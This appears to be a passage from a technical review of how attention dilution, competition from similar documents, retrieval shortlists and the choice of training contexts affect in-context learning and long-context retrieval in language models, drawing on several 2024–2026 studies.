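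Sparse attention instead gives some items a weight of exactly zero. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, studied a family of functions that replace softmax. The simplest to calculate is sparsemax, which sets each weight to

$$w_i = \max(0,\; s_i - t)$$

and chooses the threshold t so that the weights sum to one. If the evidence scores 5 and everything else scores 0, t is 4. The evidence gets all the attention, whether there are 100 other items or 10,000. If one rival also scores 5, t rises to 4.5 and each gets half. Sparsemax therefore removes dilution in this example but not competition.

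Vasylenko and colleagues also let the network adjust the scale of its scores to the context length, because a fixed scale can exclude too many useful items in long contexts. After training on sequences of 64 tokens, their network recalled 95.3% of stored associations correctly at 65,000 tokens. The task was synthetic, and each question had a precise match. In-context learning may need many moderately useful examples, and excluding them could raise the variance of its predictions.

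Other designs limit dilution by selecting whole blocks of text to attend to, but the network still has to choose the right blocks. Hu and colleagues compared two such designs, HiLS and Native Sparse Attention, using the same position encoding for both. Both kept attention about equally concentrated as the context grew. At 64,000 tokens, however, HiLS ranked a block with the required evidence first in at least one layer 95.5% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Native Sparse Attention. At 512,000 tokens, HiLS still found the right value among several 91% of the time, while Native Sparse Attention failed completely.

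The way a model encodes positions can also cause failure, even when the selection design stays the same. With rotary encoding, a common method, HiLS scored 65% on the same task at 8,192 tokens but 0% at 16,000. Adjusting the rotation speeds and sharpening attention restored the score to 65%. All these networks had only 345 million parameters, so the numbers may not apply to large language models, but the tests show that fixing dilution alone is not always enough.

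### Ten thousand documents in one context

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested these remedies on contexts of about a million tokens. They trained BlockSearch, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, to read a collection of documents and output the number of the document that answers a question. They trained it on 256 documents at a time and tested it on up to 10,000. Many of the wrong documents were hard to distinguish from the right one.

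On questions from a web search dataset, BlockSearch's accuracy fell sharply as the collection grew. The relevant document's share of the output from one of BlockSearch's later layers was 0.91 with 500 documents, 0.19 with 2,500, and 0.01 with 10,000. The size of that output fell by only about a third, so information from irrelevant documents had largely replaced the evidence.

Some attention heads still ranked the right document first when the model gave the wrong answer. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer ranked the right document first for 33% of questions, while the model answered 19% correctly.

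The researchers then trained a version with length-scaled softmax. In another version, the model scored all the documents partway through the network and kept a shortlist of 256 for the later layers. The table compares these with an ordinary retriever, which embeds each document separately, by the percentage of questions for which each method ranked the right document first.

| Method | 500 documents | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
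|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch | 96 | 44 | 19 | 0.2 |
| With length-scaled softmax | 96 | 50 | 34 | 17 |
| With a shortlist | 96 | 51 | 38 | 19 |
| Separate embeddings | 96 | 53 | 39 | 20 |

The ordinary retriever helps separate the effects of dilution and competition. It scores each document independently, so adding documents can't dilute its scores. Its accuracy still fell from 96% to 20%, presumably because the larger collection contained more documents that resembled the right one. Competition from similar documents therefore probably accounts for most of the decline on this dataset, and dilution for much of the remaining 20 points.

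On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, dilution seems to have mattered far more. As the collection grew to 10,000 documents, the ordinary retriever's accuracy fell only from 99.0% to 79.5%, while BlockSearch's fell from 97.0% to 0.5%. Length scaling raised BlockSearch's accuracy back to 56.8%, and the shortlist raised it to 78.5%.

Neither remedy fully solved the problem. With 10,000 documents, length scaling raised the relevant document's share of attention in the layer from 0.0018 to only 0.019. In another test, where relevance depended on matching particular words, the two remedies together reached 13.5%, compared with 2.9% for the ordinary retriever. Storing the documents' keys and values also took about a thousand times as much memory as storing their embeddings.

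Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model not trained for this task, scored 95.0% on the web search questions with 500 documents and 16.2% with 10,000. The ordinary retriever's decline was almost as large, so this result by itself is weak evidence of dilution in Gemini. The result does show that a long context window doesn't guarantee accurate retrieval from a million tokens. The commercial models in all these studies date from March 2026 or earlier, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so the size of the problem in the newest models is unclear.

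### A shortlist before reading

A program can also select the evidence before the model starts to answer, which shortens the context and removes some of the competing text. Du and colleagues had the model itself recite the relevant facts from the long prompt, then solve the problem in a new prompt that contained only those facts and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the long prompt, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on school maths from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method works only if the model can find the facts.

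Ordinary retrieval can choose which documents from a collection to put in the prompt. Ghaffari and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 100 HotpotQA questions, with document collections of 4,000 to 512,000 tokens. When the prompt included the whole collection, accuracy was about the same at 4,000 tokens (66%) and 32,000 (65%), then fell to 57% at 512,000. When it included only the 16 best matches from the 512,000-token collection, as ranked by BM25, accuracy was 59%.

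That small difference combines a gain and a loss. At 512,000 tokens, the shortlist contained all the necessary documents for 79 of the 100 questions. On those 79, GPT-4.1 was right 71% of the time with the shortlist and 59% with all the documents, so removing the others helped. For the other 21 questions, the shortlist left out evidence. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) warns that tests of shorter contexts often combine these two effects, making it hard to tell whether cutting text removed distractions or useful information.

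Increasing the shortlist to 192 documents raised the share of questions with complete evidence to 93%. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose to 64%, 7 points higher than with the full context (95% confidence interval: 0 to 14 points). The shortlist took up about 25,000 tokens, compared with 504,000 for the full context. At 4,000 tokens, 16 of about 29 documents included all the evidence for 94% of questions. At 512,000 tokens, reaching a similar share required 12 times as many documents, but only 5% of the collection. The best number of neighbours on the noisy curve followed the same pattern.

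## How training changes a model's use of nearby examples

A model's weights stay fixed while it makes a prediction, so its earlier training determines what it does with an example that resembles the query. The model may copy the example's answer, compare the example with the query first, or ignore the example. The same nearby example can therefore make one model's prediction more accurate and another's less accurate.

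### Copying the closest example or applying a rule

Most prompts can't reveal whether a model is copying, because copying a near example and applying the rule behind it often give the same answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, used prompts in which the two answers differ. Each prompt defines endings for made-up words, in roughly this way:

> small = -ta, big = -ro, one = -li, many = -sem
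>
> small one dof: dof-ta-li
>
> small many kep: kep-ta-sem
>
> big one mur: mur-ro-li
>
> big many bim:

The right answer is "bim-ro-sem". A model that copies the endings of the closest example, "mur-ro-li", answers "bim-ro-li" instead.

The researchers compared the probabilities that 17 models gave to the copied answer and to the answer that follows the rule. Six models gave the copied answer at least 70% of the combined probability, eight gave it at most 30%, and three fell in between. Size doesn't explain the difference, since a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters copied and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion applied the rule.

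The balance can also change as a single model trains. Using saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, Yang and colleagues blocked attention from the answer to one part of the prompt at a time. Early in training, blocking the closest example's ending affected the model's preference more than blocking the requested word ("many" in the prompt above). This reversed somewhere between 336 billion and 630 billion training tokens. But the model did no better than chance at choosing the right answer from four options until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it could not write the answer without options until about 3.6 trillion. Most of the other training runs they examined never did better than chance.

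The team taught the rule by training on artificial documents containing definitions of endings followed by requests for new combinations. When they instead penalised a small model's attention to the copied ending, that attention fell almost to zero, but the model still never wrote the right word. Further training on ordinary text that contained definitions did not help a larger model either.

### Random, similar and mixed contexts

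Fine-tuning a language model on a single task often weakens its ability to use examples. One remedy is to include examples in the training prompts.

Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Training In-Context and In-Weights Mixtures Via Contrastive Context Sampling*, compared three ways to choose those examples:

- **Random contexts** contain examples chosen without regard to the query.
- **Similar contexts** contain the examples nearest to the query, as ranked by BM25.
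- **Mixed contexts** vary. Half are random, a quarter are similar, and a quarter have one similar example among random ones. About a tenth of the training cases also include a paraphrase of the query with its answer.

To explain why the choice matters, they analysed a small transformer that can either use its examples' labels or make its own prediction from its weights. In simplified form, the weight on example i is

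$$w_i = \frac{e^{a m_i + b}}{1 + \sum_j e^{a m_j + b}}$$

where $m_i$ is the example's similarity to the query. The number a controls how much similarity matters, and b controls how much the model relies on examples in general. The 1 in the denominator is for the model's own prediction, which gets whatever weight the examples don't.

When the examples in the context are chosen at random, their labels are usually a worse guide to the answer than the model's own prediction, so training lowers b until the model ignores its context. The model then ignores even a nearby example that would have helped.

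When the examples in training prompts are similar to the query, nearly every label is close to the right answer. Training can then reduce the error just by raising b, because no prompt contains an example that the model should ignore. The model may therefore learn to use labels regardless of whether their inputs resemble the query.

A mixture of random contexts and contexts with one near example rules out both shortcuts. To do well on both kinds, the model needs a large a and a negative b, so that only similar examples get much weight. The table shows the results for five examples when a near example has a similarity of 1 and an unrelated one has 0.

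| What the model has learned | a | b | Weight on the near example, with four unrelated ones | Weight on its own prediction, with five unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore examples | 0 | −5 | 0.7% | 97% |
| Use every example | 0 | 5 | 20% | 0.1% |
| Compare them with the query | 10 | −5 | 99% | 97% |

The analysis assumes that the model's own prediction is better than a random example's label but worse than a very similar example's label. If the model's own predictions were already perfect, its best policy would be to ignore the examples.

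Malu and colleagues tested the three methods on four language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks included translation from English into four languages, 11 tasks in which the model turned questions into database queries, and three in which it turned requests in several languages into formal commands. The main experiments used 50,000 training cases and at most five examples per prompt.

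The results generally followed the theory. Models trained with random contexts gained little from a related example. Those trained with similar contexts became less accurate on queries without close neighbours. Training with mixed contexts beat ordinary fine-tuning at every level of similarity, while each of the other methods did worse than ordinary fine-tuning at either high or low similarity. The partial exception was an artificial puzzle about matching two sequences, where training with similar contexts worked best unless the examples were very close to the query.

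Blind copying can make a model return the translation of the wrong sentence. A Qwen model trained with similar contexts was asked to translate a sentence about adverse reactions in clinical trials into Lithuanian, but it returned, word for word, the translation of an example about the lactose in a tablet. A small Llama model was asked to translate a sentence about the Iraq Study Group's report into Tamil, but it returned an example's translation about a fire at Abu Ghraib prison, although the two sentences had only the word "Iraq" in common.

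Models trained with mixed contexts translated both sentences, although the Tamil translation credited the report to Iraqi journalists. This error is the copying effect described earlier, but here the copied examples were not close to the query.

Making the training examples more similar to the query can worsen the problem. Adding a paraphrase of every query to the pool and always retrieving the nearest examples improved accuracy on queries with close neighbours but sharply reduced it on the rest. The answer was always available in the context, so the model could answer largely without learning how to translate.

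It is less certain that a single context must contain both near and unrelated examples. In the experiments, training on a mixture of all-random and all-similar contexts worked about as well as the full method without its paraphrases. In theory, a model trained on this mixture could learn to judge the context as a whole, and then make mistakes when one near example appeared among several unrelated ones. Malu and colleagues suggest that real similar contexts already provide some contrast, because even the nearest five examples differ in how close they are to the query.

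### When longer training contexts weaken knowledge

The amount of relevant text in the training context can also affect how much a model learns to rely on context. If the context supplies the information needed for a prediction, training is less likely to store that information in the model's weights.

Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, tested this by training language models from scratch with context windows of 512 to 32,768 tokens. The models had 20 million to 750 million parameters, and each trained on a total of 10 billion tokens over four passes through a collection of long books.

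Longer windows helped only up to a point. Scores on multiple-choice questions without supporting documents and on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, peaked at a window of about 2,048 tokens. The models predicted ordinary text best with a window of about 8,192 tokens. The pattern was the same at all four model sizes.

To check whether length alone was responsible, the researchers filled the windows with 512-token pieces of different books. The window size then made almost no difference to how well the two smallest models predicted text. Both the improvement and the later decline therefore depended on having related text far back in the window.

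The models may have declined because they had little training on short inputs, rather than because they stored less knowledge. The test questions averaged only 65 tokens for multiple choice and 135 for SuperGLUE, but in a training window of 32,768 tokens, only 1.6% of the tokens have fewer than 512 others before them. The stitched windows don't rule this out, because each piece started a new passage, so the model was still trained to predict text with little relevant text before it. Among the sets of ordinary text, the best training window was also longer for those with longer passages.

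Uzunoglu and colleagues also proved that a longer context can reduce the information that the weights need to hold. If $I_k$ is the least information about the task that the weights need to keep the error below a given level with k tokens of context, then

$$I_m \le I_k \quad \text{for } m > k$$

A model with the longer context can ignore the extra tokens and make the same predictions as before. This shows that the weights could hold less, but not that training makes them hold less.

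Every model in the comparison trained on the same number of tokens, but the amount of computation varied. For the largest model, the longest window took more than three times as many processor hours as the shortest. With equal computation, the short-window models could have trained on more text. The best window might also be different for larger models or for training on more than 10 billion tokens, so 2,048 and 8,192 are not general limits.

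### Relevant sentences that make a model dependent

The same researchers then varied the relevance of the context while keeping its length roughly constant. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions in law, health, economics and psychology. Each training question came with eight short sentences written by another language model. None, four or all eight of these sentences were about the question's subject and supported the right answer, and the rest were about another subject.

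The table gives the percentage of new questions that the models answered correctly, averaged over the four subjects. The first number in each cell is for training with eight unrelated sentences, and the second is for training with eight relevant ones.

| Model size | Tested with supporting sentences | Tested with no sentences | Tested with misleading sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.7 → 73.8 | 28.6 → 23.2 | 25.6 → 8.9 |
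| 1.7 billion | 68.5 → 79.6 | 40.6 → 37.0 | 32.2 → 17.7 |
| 4 billion | 81.2 → 87.8 | 54.4 → 49.1 | 39.0 → 22.3 |
| 8 billion | 84.1 → 89.7 | 57.6 → 55.9 | 41.5 → 23.5 |
| 14 billion | 86.3 → 89.8 | 64.7 → 58.4 | 43.0 → 28.5 |

Training with relevant sentences improved performance when the test sentences were also helpful, but reduced it otherwise. The largest model gained only 3.5 points with helpful test sentences, but lost 6.3 points when the test had none and 14.5 when they were misleading. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the loss without test sentences was not statistically significant.

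The unfamiliar format of a question with no sentences before it can't explain these losses. When the researchers put eight unrelated sentences before each test question, the models trained on relevant sentences still scored 3.7 to 7.5 points lower than those trained on unrelated ones.

The setup resembles training with similar contexts. The relevant sentences always supported the right answer, so the models never had to learn when to ignore them. Including some misleading sentences in training might reduce the harm, but the experiment didn't test this.

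The effect depends partly on which layers are trained. In a further test on three of the smaller models, the researchers trained either only the attention layers or only the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and are often linked to stored knowledge. Training only attention gave results that were 2 to 9 points better with supporting sentences but 6 to 12 points worse with misleading ones.

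Because these sentences are not solved examples, the results apply only indirectly to in-context learning. Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained very small transformers on artificial tasks with varying numbers of examples in the prompt, then tested them with examples that followed a wrong rule. On tasks that transformed strings of bits or letters, models trained with more examples per prompt relied more heavily on the examples in the test. The number of training examples made no such difference on digit-by-digit arithmetic, and little on a simple cipher. The researchers think that training with more examples makes a model more dependent on them when using the examples is easier to learn than storing the rule.

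### Does retrieval in training have to match retrieval in use?

A company might fine-tune a model with random examples and later switch to retrieving nearby ones, or replace one retriever with another. Two studies tested such changes directly.

*RARe* (Tejaswi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) concerns embedding models used for document search. Before embedding a new query, the model received five examples, each an earlier search query paired with a relevant document. Adding examples to existing embedding models without further training usually made their search results worse, so the models had to be trained to use the examples.

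The researchers trained one model with random examples and another with examples retrieved by BM25, then tested each with both kinds. On most datasets, using retrieved examples in both training and testing gave the best results. Using them at only one stage generally beat using random examples at both.

The ArguAna dataset was an exception. The model trained with retrieved examples did worst there when tested with random examples, and the queries in the examples were much shorter than the test queries.

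The gains were small. Averaged over all the datasets, E5-Mistral scored 49.9 out of 100 on a measure of ranking quality with retrieved examples at both stages, and 48.7 with random ones. A version trained without examples also scored 48.7.

Always including examples in training had a larger effect. On seven datasets, a Llama 3 model trained without examples scored 52.9. A model trained only with examples scored 54.2 when tested with examples, but 46.7 when tested without them. Leaving the examples out of 30% of the training cases raised the score without examples to 53.5 and kept the score with examples at 54.2. As with the mixed contexts for translation, some variety in training kept the model from depending on one kind of context.

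In *VICTR*, Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a mismatch on a two-armed robot. At each step, the program retrieves a one-second segment from 10 recorded demonstrations of the task, and the model uses it to choose the next movements. One retriever picks the segment that looks most like the current camera image, while the other picks the segment at the most similar stage of the task, because a scene can look much the same before and after an important step.

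They trained one model with each retriever and tested both models with both retrievers. Each model did best with the retriever it was trained with, but still worked to some extent with the other. However, using the same retriever in training and testing could not make up for a poor retriever. Thomas and colleagues' fine-tuning of TabPFN had also worked best when examples were retrieved the same way in training and testing.

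Retrieval during training doesn't have to match retrieval on the working robot exactly. In training, the stage-based retriever used progress estimates from a model that had access to the end of each recording. On the robot, a different model estimated progress from only what had happened so far. On eight tasks that were not in the training data, the robot still succeeded in 23.8% of attempts with stage-based retrieval, compared with 15.0% with visual retrieval and 6.2% without demonstrations. With only 80 attempts per method, the difference in success rate between the two retrievers could be due to chance. The average share of each task completed was also higher with stage-based retrieval, at 55.5% compared with 42.1% for visual retrieval.

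Macesanu and colleagues also tried GPT-6 Astra, which had no training on their robot, on two of the unseen tasks. It placed a square on a peg in one of five attempts with the same 10 demonstrations, and in one of five without any. It never completed the other task, sorting items into containers, with or without demonstrations. The researchers think Astra could already work out what the tasks required and mainly had difficulty controlling the arms precisely.
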